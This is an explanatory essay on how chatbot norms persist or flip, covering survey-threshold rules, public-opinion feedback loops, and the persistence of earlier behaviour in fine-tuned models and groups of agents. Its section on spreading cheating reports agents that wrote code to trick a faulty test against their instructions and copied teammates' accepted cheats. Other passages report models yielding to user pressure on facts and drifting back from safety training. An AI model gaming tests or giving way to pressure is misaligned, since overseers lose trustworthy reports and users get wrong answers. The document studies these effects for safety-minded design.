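Suppose that 46 people in 100 support a norm against imitating dead relatives whatever the chatbot does, 46 oppose it whatever the chatbot does, and the other 8 agree with whatever the chatbot is doing. Surveys then show 54 per cent support while the norm is in force and 46 per cent while it is not. Call the midpoint, 50, the underlying support $u$, and the 4 points on either side of it the pull $f$. The support signal is

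$$s=\begin{cases}u+f & \text{if the norm is in force}\\ u-f & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The developer withdraws the norm when $u+f$ falls below $L$, so underlying support $u$ has to fall below $L-f$. Likewise, $u$ has to rise above $U+f$ before the developer adopts the norm. With thresholds of 47 and 53 and a pull $f$ of 4 points, the effective thresholds are 43 and 57, and the band is 14 points wide instead of 6. Even a single threshold of 50 acts like a pair at 46 and 54, which creates a band of width $2f$ that the developer didn't have to design.

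The table shows how the pull delays a norm that is not yet in force, assuming underlying support settles at 54 per cent and the developer polls 1,000 people every week.

| Pull $f$ | A threshold of 50 acts like | Thresholds of 47 and 53 act like | Surveys show | Average wait with 47 and 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47 and 53 | 54% | 1.4 weeks |
| 2 | 48 and 52 | 45 and 55 | 52% | 3.8 weeks |
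| 4 | 46 and 54 | 43 and 57 | 50% | 35 weeks |
| 6 | 44 and 56 | 41 and 59 | 48% | 24 or 25 years |

The pull does prevent false reversals. If underlying support is 50 per cent and $f$ is 4, a norm with a single threshold of 50 reverses about once every three and a half years, compared with 26 times a year without the pull. But the developer did not choose this extra stability and may not know about it.

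The norm's pull on public opinion also makes every decision look right afterwards. With thresholds of 47 and 53 per cent and a pull of 4 points, the developer adopts the norm when surveyed support passes 53 per cent, and support then climbs to 61. If the developer later withdraws the norm at 47, support drops to 39. Both shifts happen without any change in people's underlying views.

Periodic reviews that give the current norm no special weight would not solve this problem. Suppose underlying support for a norm is 50 per cent in both Canada, where it is in force, and Australia, where it is not. If the status quo pulls opinion 4 points towards itself, a review will measure 54 per cent support in Canada and 46 per cent in Australia. Each developer will then have a clear majority for keeping its current policy, and larger surveys or more frequent reviews will not change that.

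### When people turn against it

Now suppose the 8 people in the middle dislike whatever the chatbot is doing. Support is then 46 per cent while the norm is in force and 54 per cent while it is not. Even with perfect polls, a developer that adopts the norm above 53 per cent and withdraws it below 47 will keep switching indefinitely, because support falls to 46 after each adoption and returns to 54 after each withdrawal.

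If $r$ is the size of this reaction, the effective thresholds are $L+r$ and $U-r$, so the reaction narrows the band by $2r$. To prevent endless switching, the band must be wider than twice the reaction. With a 6-point band and a 4-point reaction, the effective thresholds cross. The developer adopts the norm when underlying support is above 49 and withdraws it when that support is below 51, so between 49 and 51 the developer switches at every reading. Outside that range the norm settles. At 52, for instance, surveys show 48 per cent support once the norm is in force, which is just enough to keep it.

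Polling error means that the band must be much wider than the minimum. Thresholds of 45 and 55 are 10 points apart, which is more than twice a 4-point reaction, but the reaction makes them act like thresholds of 49 and 51. With weekly polls of 1,000 people and underlying support of 50 per cent, the norm would change 14 times a year. The developer would need thresholds of 41 and 59 to get back to one false reversal every 24 or 25 years.

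A reaction may also take time to build. Suppose that each month support moves a tenth of the way towards the level it would eventually reach. After the developer adopts the norm at 53 per cent, support drifts down towards 46 and falls below 47 in the nineteenth month. The developer then withdraws the norm, and support takes another 19 months to climb back to 53. Anyone looking at three years of surveys would see a slow swing in public opinion and might look for its causes in the news rather than in the norm.

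A persistence requirement does not stop this cycle, because the reaction lasts as long as the norm does. Requiring two monthly readings in a row would only lengthen each half of the cycle by a month. The requirement would help if the norm annoyed people only at first and the developer waited longer than the annoyance lasted.

### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have studied this kind of reaction for decades, and they also compare it to a thermostat. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public is the thermostat and government policy is the temperature. Surveys rarely ask people what level of spending they want. They ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. The answer, $R$, depends on the gap between the policy that people prefer, $P^*$, and the policy they have, $P$:

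$$R=P^*-P$$

If spending rises and people's preferred level stays the same, fewer of them will ask for more.

Wlezien tested the model on American survey answers and federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured opinion as net support, the percentage who said "too little" was being spent minus the percentage who said "too much". Allowing for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, each 1 per cent rise in the defence budget lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. A 1 per cent rise in the total social budget lowered net support for more social spending by only 0.18 points, and people mostly did not respond to the budgets of individual programmes. Wlezien's explanation is that they heard less about those budgets. Similarly, a chatbot norm that few people have heard of would probably provoke little reaction.

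*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) shows how far answers can swing when nobody changes their mind. In its example, policy alternates between a party that wants more government and one that wants less. A third of the public wants at least as much government as the first party, a third wants no more than the second party, and a third wants something in between. If everyone has to answer either "do more" or "do less", the people in between say "do less" under the first party and "do more" under the second, so the share saying "do more" is 33.3 per cent under the first party and 66.7 per cent under the second.

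A developer could easily cause the same problem by asking whether a chatbot should be stricter or less strict than it is now. If opinion divided as in this example, the band would have to be more than 33 points wide to prevent endless switching. The developer can avoid this source of reaction by asking whether the chatbot should follow a particular norm, without mentioning what it does now.

It would not necessarily avoid the others. Coggins and colleagues tested whether American opinion tends to move away from the party of the president, using 34 series on different issues. It did so on 20 of the 21 issues where the parties regularly disagree, and the movement was statistically significant on about half of those. But opinion showed no clear reaction on ten issues without steady party conflict, such as space exploration and aid to cities, even though many of the questions asked about doing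 more or less. So the wording alone doesn't produce the effect, and people also need some cue about which way policy is moving.

Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people instead rose by roughly four to seven points a decade, whichever party was in power. Coggins and colleagues attribute the rise to social movements, historical events and younger generations replacing older ones. On questions like these, a developer would have less reason to worry that the public will react against a norm, and more reason to worry about updating it too late.

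A developer could use the sizes of these reactions to estimate roughly how wide a band it might need. American opinion moved away from the president's party by an average of 0.44 points a year on abortion and 2.4 points a year on defence. Over eight years, those rates would add up to about 3.5 points and 19 points. A band would have to be wider than the whole swing, so 10 points would be ample for abortion but far too narrow for defence. No one has measured the corresponding swing for an AI norm.

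In a later study, *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) examined American opinion on education, health, welfare and the environment from 1973 to 2019. They found that people responded to total social spending and to the president's party, but did not generally respond to spending in each area separately. If people treat chatbots the same way, support for a norm about dead relatives could fall because the developer has become stricter about something else, even though that norm has not changed.

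Wlezien's model also suggests that an intermediate norm could end the cycle. A government can adjust spending by a few per cent until people stop asking for more or less, but a norm that is either on or off overshoots what people in the middle want each time it switches. In the example with three groups, a policy halfway between the two parties would leave a third wanting more, a third wanting less and a third satisfied. For the dead relatives, that policy might be to imitate only people who recorded their consent. An intermediate norm would make public opinion react less, whereas a wider band would only make the norm less likely to switch when opinion reacts.

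### Whether people would be won over or put off

Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect even for democracy, which is well studied. An older theory holds that people who live in a democracy grow to support it, which is a pull on opinion. According to The Living Library's *In the Mood for Democracy?*, Claassen instead found that support for democracy in 135 countries fell when democracy expanded and rose when it shrank. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* re-examines that finding and raises the possibility that it depends on researchers' choices in the analysis.

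For AI, there is more evidence of persuasion than of reaction. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. In a third study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time when it knew basic facts about the person it was talking to.

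Those systems argued for a position, though, while a chatbot that refuses to imitate a dead husband may give no reasons, and the widow may be more annoyed than persuaded. Both effects can also occur together. On X, publishing a note raised approval of it among people who shared its author's views and lowered approval among opponents. A developer who measured only overall opinion might find an $f$ near zero and miss that the norm was moving the two groups' opinions further apart.

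### Counting the same opinion twice

An AI system and its users could reinforce each other until everyone is confident of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. People tell an AI system what they believe, the system combines their beliefs and repeats the result to them, and they treat it as independent evidence. Each person's original opinion then counts again in every round.

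In their model, one AI system and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them takes a new measurement with random error. The system gives each person's reported belief a weight $a$, and each person gives the system's belief a weight $b$. People don't talk to each other. Over two steps, confidence passes from the people to the system and back, and is multiplied by $(N-1)ab$. If

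$$(N-1)ab>1$$

this borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to time. The early errors therefore always outweigh the later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of converging on the true number. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches it.

The outcome changes sharply around 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group converged on the truth. At 1.0, it was still moving toward the truth but was overconfident, and at 1.1, every run ended at a wrong number.

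With 100 people and one AI system, the product passes 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. A larger group would raise the product if the weights stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights probably shrink as the group grows, since people care less about a poll of five million strangers than about a talk with five friends. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting.

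A contested norm may have no true value for people to estimate, but their views on it could still depend on a factual estimate, such as how often imitations of dead relatives distress the bereaved. If they all get their estimate from a chatbot that learned it from them, 90 per cent support for a norm could rest on very little evidence. A two-threshold rule cannot detect this, because the measured support is both high and steady.

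Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all the opinions, summarised them and gave the summary back to the simulated people. The researchers told these people how much to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and ended up near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

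This shows that the loop can turn an even split into near-unanimity, but not that it would do so among real people. One model simulated everyone, so its biases may have determined where opinion ended up. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, whereas real people would see what happened when a chatbot followed the norm.

The evidence from real users is mixed. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 of these conversations, from 167,062 users over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in the users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion.

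Over the year, those ideas became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether variety began to fall faster when the website moved to a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three version changes, though for one of them the other measures gave unclear or conflicting results. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six variants of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

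Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at about the same time, such as the kind of work people brought to the website. The study also measured the variety of people's messages rather than their support for a norm. People could write about fewer topics without changing their minds about any of them, so the study gives no estimate of $f$.

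### Assistants that hold people to their earlier values

The model by Tomašev and colleagues does not need anyone to believe anything false. In it, each person has a personal assistant whose estimate $M$ follows the person's values $V$ at a learning rate $\lambda$. The assistant also influences the person. Without random variation and the influence of friends, the person's values change according to

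$$V(t+1)=V(t)+\alpha\,[M(t)-V(t)]+w\,[E(t)-V(t)]$$

Here $E$ stands for the values that would best suit present circumstances, $w$ is how quickly people learn from those circumstances, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence. Because $M$ is based on the past, the middle term pulls people back towards what they used to think.

Suppose $E$ moves steadily at speed $v$. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed. For $M$ to keep up, $\lambda(V-M)$ must equal $v$, so the assistant lags behind its user by $v/\lambda$. The user lags behind circumstances by

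$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

The table applies these formulas with the paper's default values, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$. The last column shows roughly how many steps people need to make up two thirds of the distance after a sudden change in circumstances.

| Influence $\alpha$ | Learning rate $\lambda$ | Assistant's lag behind user | User's lag behind circumstances | Steps to recover |
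|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 41 |

In the first three rows, the assistant's lag behind its user stays at 0.02 while the user's own lag grows sixfold. A developer who checked only whether assistants matched their users would see no difference between an assistant with no influence and one that holds its user back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep using an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date.

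In their simulations of 1,000 users, recovery from sudden change was also slower when the assistant had more influence. It took much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1. Faster learning helps, as the last row of the table shows.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the basic model always settles, and its equations do not allow it to oscillate on the way. Any oscillation from fast updating, which they warn may happen in practice, must therefore come from something outside the model. One possible cause is a threshold, since an assistant that switches between two behaviours can provoke a reaction large enough to switch it back.

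A norm that one company sets for everybody is closer to an extension of the model in which the developer's values, $C$, also pull on every assistant. People then not only lag but also settle permanently between $C$ and the values that suit their circumstances. For example, two groups that would otherwise settle at +1 and −1 end up at +0.5 and −0.5 if $C$ is 0 and the developer's pull is as strong as people's own learning. If $C$ were a norm that switched when opinion crossed a threshold, this permanent shift would be the pull $f$.

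The paper estimates none of these strengths from data. It also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that all assistants and users respond equally strongly. The formulas show which quantities a developer would need to measure, but not whether $f$ is half a point or ten points.

### Asking people who have had little contact with the AI

The simplest remedy is to survey people who don't use the chatbot, since it can't have persuaded them directly. But they may be older or more suspicious of AI than its users, and they have no experience of the norm in practice. If one person in five is a non-user, the developer has to contact 5,000 people to interview 1,000 non-users. The group will also shrink as the product spreads.

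A well-publicised norm could also put off people who have never used the chatbot. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien find that people learn from newspapers and television which way policy is moving, and that the public as a whole responds, including people who pay little attention to politics.

Non-users are more useful for comparison. Suppose that after a developer adopts a norm, support rises from 47 to 58 per cent among users and from 45 to 48 per cent among non-users. The 3-point rise among non-users probably reflects events that affected everyone, which leaves 8 of the users' 11 points to attribute to the chatbot. Adopting a norm moves support by $2f$, so the pull, $f$, is 4 points among users. If half the public uses the chatbot, the pull on the whole public is about 2 points. The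 estimate will be wrong if news of the adoption also moved non-users, or if the two groups would have diverged anyway.

A randomised trial would avoid the second problem. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run such trials, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To measure $f$, a developer could apply the norm to a random half of its users for three months and then ask both halves what they think of it. If the developer surveyed 5,000 people in each half, the difference in support would have a standard error of 1 point, which is small enough to detect a pull of 2 points among users.

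The trial has its own drawbacks. Two users with identical requests would get opposite answers, and a developer could hardly justify removing protection against stalking for half its users to measure their opinions. Three months may also be too short to detect an influence that acts over years.

### Subtracting the support that the AI has produced

A developer that has estimated the pull, $\hat f$, can subtract it from measured support while the norm is in force and add it while the norm is not. In the trust model, the equivalent correction is exact. If the AI system could remove its own influence from people's reports, only their independent evidence would remain and the feedback loop would disappear.

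In practice the estimate will be wrong, and overestimating the pull is much worse than underestimating it. If the true pull is $f$ and the estimate is $\hat f$, the effective thresholds become $L-(f-\hat f)$ and $U+(f-\hat f)$. This table assumes thresholds of 47 and 53 and a true pull of 4 points.

| Estimated pull | Effective thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 and 57 | Real change faces a long delay |
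| 2 | 45 and 55 | The delay is shorter |
| 4 | 47 and 53 | The rule works as intended |
| 6 | 49 and 51 | Polling error causes frequent reversals |
| 8 | The thresholds cross | The norm switches endlessly if underlying support is between 49 and 51 |

Discounting too much for the norm's pull on public opinion has the same effect as a public that reacts against the norm. If the developer overestimates that pull by more than half the width of the band, the correction itself can cause endless switching.

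Timing can also make the norm oscillate. Suppose underlying support is 54 per cent, but surveys show 50 while the norm is not in force. The developer adds 4 points, gets 54 and adopts the norm. A week later the chatbot has not yet persuaded anyone, so surveys still show 50, but the developer now subtracts 4 points, gets 46 and withdraws the norm. To prevent this, the developer has to phase in the subtraction no faster than the chatbot's influence builds up. Given both risks, subtracting perhaps half of the estimated influence would be sensible.

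Whether the developer should subtract anything depends on why people changed their minds. Some may have seen that the norm worked, for example because a friend was grateful that a chatbot had refused to play her father. That is a good reason to support the norm, and ignoring it would discard the best evidence the public has. Others may support the norm only because the chatbot kept telling them it was right, or because they have forgotten that a chatbot could behave differently. A trial that measures $f$ can't separate these reasons, although interviews might help.

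The developer also has an interest in how its influence on public opinion is estimated, because it can choose a low estimate to keep a norm or a high one to drop it. Letting outside researchers make the estimate, and publishing the method before the results are known, would make this harder.

A chatbot can avoid some of its influence on public opinion by refusing a request briefly and saying that people disagree about the rule, without arguing that the rule is right. Its refusals would still make the norm familiar, but it would no longer be trying to persuade the people whose poll answers decide whether the norm stays.

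## How earlier norms persist in trained models and groups of agents

A two-threshold rule stores its memory in a written record of whether the norm is in force, and the norm's influence on public opinion can add to that memory. The AI system may also have its own memory, which would create hysteresis that nobody designed. A chatbot trained for a year to refuse a request might keep refusing after the developer withdraws the norm, and a group of AI agents might keep a habit that its members picked up from each other.

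### The raise-and-lower test

A developer can test for hysteresis by raising the pressure for a new norm until behaviour changes, lowering it until behaviour changes back, and comparing the two switching points. Suppose the norm is that a chatbot should refuse to imitate dead relatives, and the pressure is the percentage of training examples in which it refuses. The developer trains the model on a set with no refusals, then on one with 10 per cent, and so on up to 100, then comes back down in the same steps. After each step, the developer counts how many of 1,000 test requests the chatbot refuses. If it starts refusing most of them at 60 per cent on the way up and stops at 30 per cent on the way down, the model has a hysteresis band 30 points wide. If both changes happen at the same percentage, the model shows no hysteresis.

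A system that responds slowly can appear to have a hysteresis band when it doesn't. For example, a slow thermometer in a pan of water reads too low as the water heats and too high as it cools. The developer therefore has to hold each test level until behaviour stops changing, or repeat the test more slowly and see whether the gap between the rising and falling results shrinks.

Many experiments take the easier approach of comparing two systems with different histories under the same current pressure. A difference between them shows that history matters at that level of pressure, but it doesn't show where either switch happens or how wide the band between the two switching points is.

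Nobody appears to have run the full hysteresis test on a moral norm. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) comes closest, because it measured how much pressure it took to move groups of agents in each direction. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) and *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) each raised a pressure and then lowered it, but compared behaviour at only one level of pressure. The other experiments described here show only that past conditions affect later behaviour.

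### Within one conversation

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, had eight small open models make choices for a fictional character, such as whether Alex should return all, half or none of a €30 credit received by accident. Before each choice, the model read about an unrelated good, bad or neutral thing the character had once done. In five of the eight models, the probability of the most moral choice was significantly higher after a good history than after a bad one. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points across the models, and most of it came from the good histories.

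When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the same history to a different person, the effect shrank in four models, but the history still changed the choices of three. Some models were therefore responding partly to the mention of a good or bad deed, regardless of who did it. The study did not raise and then lower any variable, so it does not identify switching points.

Shnaidman did increase pressure on models and then withdraw it, although the pressure concerned facts rather than norms. A user asks a multiple-choice question and argues for a wrong answer, at first mildly and then insistently. The user then tells the model to ignore those arguments and answer from factual knowledge. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that two of the seven models assigned to the wrong answer. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder set covering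 many subjects.

| Model and questions | No pressure | Strong pressure | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6 | 92.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8.1 | 97.1 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 10.5 | 82.6 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1 | 91.5 | 75.0 |

The tests covered 14 combinations, pairing each of seven models with two sets of questions. Asking the model to ignore the pressure restored its original behaviour in only 2 combinations, and having the user admit the mistake also worked in only 2. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it worked in all 14. Deleting only the most insistent message was much less effective. In five badly affected combinations, pressure had made the wrong answer 46 points more probable, and deleting that message reduced the increase to 41 points.

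The memory is therefore in the text of the conversation. The model rereads the whole text each time it answers, so earlier messages can still affect its answer after an instruction to disregard them. The text also contains the model's own wrong answers, and Shnaidman could not separate their effect from that of the user's messages.

This kind of persistence is the easiest for a developer to remove, because a new conversation starts without the old text. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations might carry over the old norm, but Shnaidman did not test such assistants.

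### After further training

Training changes the model itself, so starting a new conversation does not undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. They call this tendency elasticity.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved each model at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its examples, was lower in all 27 comparisons when later versions were trained on earlier answers. They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. However, some of the differences were tiny, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

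In another, more telling experiment, the researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, and the fine-tuning set is small by comparison. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive that when a little new training disturbs the model,

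$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the original and fine-tuning data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are how far the model moves away from each. If the original data are a thousand times larger, the model moves about a thousand times further from its fine-tuned behaviour than from its original behaviour. Two springs joined end to end follow the same equation, with stiffness in place of size, because the weaker spring does most of the stretching.

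But elasticity is different from hysteresis, because an ideal spring returns to the same length regardless of its past. Elasticity favours the behaviour the model learned first, whichever norm is now in force. In the raise-and-lower test, it would move both switching points up. The chatbot would need more refusing examples before it started to refuse, and would stop refusing sooner as their number fell. A norm that goes against the original training would then be hard to establish and easy to lose, even after years in force.

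*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples. Those that differ most from what the fine-tuned model would have written are the most likely to return it to its earlier behavior. A developer could look for such examples before an update.

When a developer trains a model on several things in turn, the latest training usually overrides the earlier training. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned four customer-support tasks in sequence. Its score on the first task, working out what a customer wants, fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end. With the order reversed, the model scored 98.9 on this task, which now came last, and its score on the new first task fell from 42.3 to 27.4.

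A model can also regain what it loses in this way. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), training a model to count objects in pictures lowered its average score on other tasks from 0.76 to 0.63. Training it next on questions about medical images raised the average to 0.74, although the other tasks did not include those images either. These experiments concern skills, but they suggest that a norm the developer has trained away could return after an unrelated update.

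Pollanen's experiment looks more like a test for hysteresis. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Pollanen treats a higher value of β, a training setting, as more pressure. One copy of a model trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. Over five repetitions, the second copy did worse on three logic questions, averaging −0.12 compared with +0.29 for the first. A positive score means a correct answer.

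Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second copy also had twice as much training, which might explain the difference. It is also unclear that the pressure went up, since a higher β in DPO is usually understood to keep a model closer to its starting point. To test whether the extra training explains the difference, a researcher would need a third copy trained for 400 steps at 0.01.

### Models that behave alike and then diverge

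A model's history can matter even if its present behaviour shows no sign of it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a small, partly trained model and trained each on 500 million more tokens (pieces of words) of a single kind of text. They trained one on ordinary web pages, for example, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six identically to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards the copies refused about equally often.

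Next, the researchers gave every copy the same DPO training, which aimed to make answers more helpful. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24. Training the two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers had a similar side effect, lowering the web copy's refusal rate by 17 points and the safety copy's by 6.

The order of the texts also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusals later fell by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. Training another copy on text about norms, including OpenAI's Model Spec, gave no consistent protection.

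The effect may be small in commercial models. It shrank from about 9 points to 0.5 when the researchers added the same amount of safety text to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion. The copy trained on safety text also refused harmless requests more often, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than got better at distinguishing which requests to refuse.

This shows path dependence, but it isn't a raise-and-lower test because nobody tried to reverse the training. It does mean that a developer can't assume two models with the same refusal rate today will still match after the next update.

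### Conventions in groups of agents

Ashery and colleagues studied groups of agents playing a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last few rounds and does not know it belongs to a group. Even so, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent.

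To test how firmly a group kept to its letter, the researchers started with full agreement on one of two letters and added committed agents, which always played the other. They called a letter strong if groups tended to settle on it when left alone, and weak otherwise. Overturning the strong letter took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Across four models, the committed share needed to change the group's letter ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (16 in a group of 24).

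The researchers started from each letter in turn, so their method gives two switching points. Suppose a group needs 20 per cent of its members committed to letter M before it moves from Q to M, and 40 per cent committed to Q before it moves back. If we count commitment to M as positive and to Q as negative, the switching points are +20 and −40, so the band is 60 points wide and centred at −10. The width comes from the agents' memory of past rounds, and the centre's position reflects the model's preference for M.

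With one model, Llama-3.1-70B, groups that started on the weak letter moved to the strong one without any committed agents. Both switching points were on the same side of zero, so a group under no pressure ended up with the strong letter whatever its history. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this preference, because Llama-3.1 agents picked the two letters about equally often in their first round and favoured one only by the third.

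The 2 and 67 per cent figures also depend on how long the researchers waited, which for most models was 30 rounds per agent. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simpler agents that copy what most of their neighbours have recently done and change nothing if there is a tie. Longer memories slowed change, but in many set-ups a committed minority that moved around eventually converted everyone. Some of the persistence that Ashery and colleagues measured may therefore reflect slow change rather than a lasting band. Their experiment also shows how a habit of coordination persists when the norm is a letter with no moral content. Agents might more readily abandon a norm they had been trained to regard as wrong.

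### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code to trick it. Their instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected.

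The table compares agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted with agents that had not. These results are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, same conversation, empty record | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, new agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

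The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation but mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. As in Shnaidman's experiment, most of the memory was in the text the agent could still see. Cheating also spread from a single planted cheater to 30 per cent of agents in networks of 256 agents without any acceptance labels. But when those networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

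Vaid also tried to withdraw the approval by adding a line that said an audit had reversed it. Copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. This resembles lowering the pressure, but the agents read about the approval and its reversal at the same time, and they could still see the cheating code. An agent could copy it because the team seemed to allow it or because it was the only code that passed, and the audit removed only the first reason.

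Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### What a developer should measure

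If a model resists change, the thresholds in the written rule understate the real band. Suppose a developer adopts a norm above 53 per cent support and withdraws it below 47, and trains the chatbot on people's votes, so that 54 per cent support means 54 per cent refusing examples. Let $p_{up}$ and $p_{down}$ be the model's own switching points. The chatbot changes only when both the rule and the model have switched, so the real thresholds are

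$$U_{real}=\max(U,p_{up}),\qquad L_{real}=\min(L,p_{down})$$

The switching points from the earlier example, 60 and 30, make the real band 30 points wide instead of 6. At 54 per cent support, the norm is officially in force but the chatbot still agrees to most requests. If support later rises above 60 and then falls to 40, the developer withdraws the norm but the chatbot still refuses.

A developer can avoid this by training only on examples of refusal once the norm is in force, and only on examples of agreement after withdrawing it. Resistance then makes a switch slower and more expensive, but it does not widen the band as long as training continues until behaviour has changed.

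To check that, the developer should give the model the same requests before and after each switch, using several wordings of each because rewording alone can change what a model does. Testing a model that never had the norm also helps, since a chatbot that refuses 15 per cent of requests after the norm is withdrawn may have refused the same share before it existed. Arithmetic training was enough to reduce refusals in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, so the developer should repeat the check after every update, even those unrelated to the norm.

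Tests on single agents in new conversations would miss the effects that Vaid found. If agents work in teams, the developer should also test new agents that can see the old team's records. The developer should then remove examples of the old norm from those records, because telling the agents that the norm has changed may not be enough.

Developers can reliably undo a switch if they save a copy of the model beforehand. Restoring the copy removes the effects of all later training, including any improvements, just as deleting a conversation removes the effects of its earlier messages. The loss is small after four days, the time OpenAI took to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but large after a year.

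The developer should record when the chatbot's behaviour changed as well as when the written norm did. Users respond to what the chatbot does, so a developer who measures the new norm's effect on public opinion from the date the document changed may be measuring the effect of the old norm.
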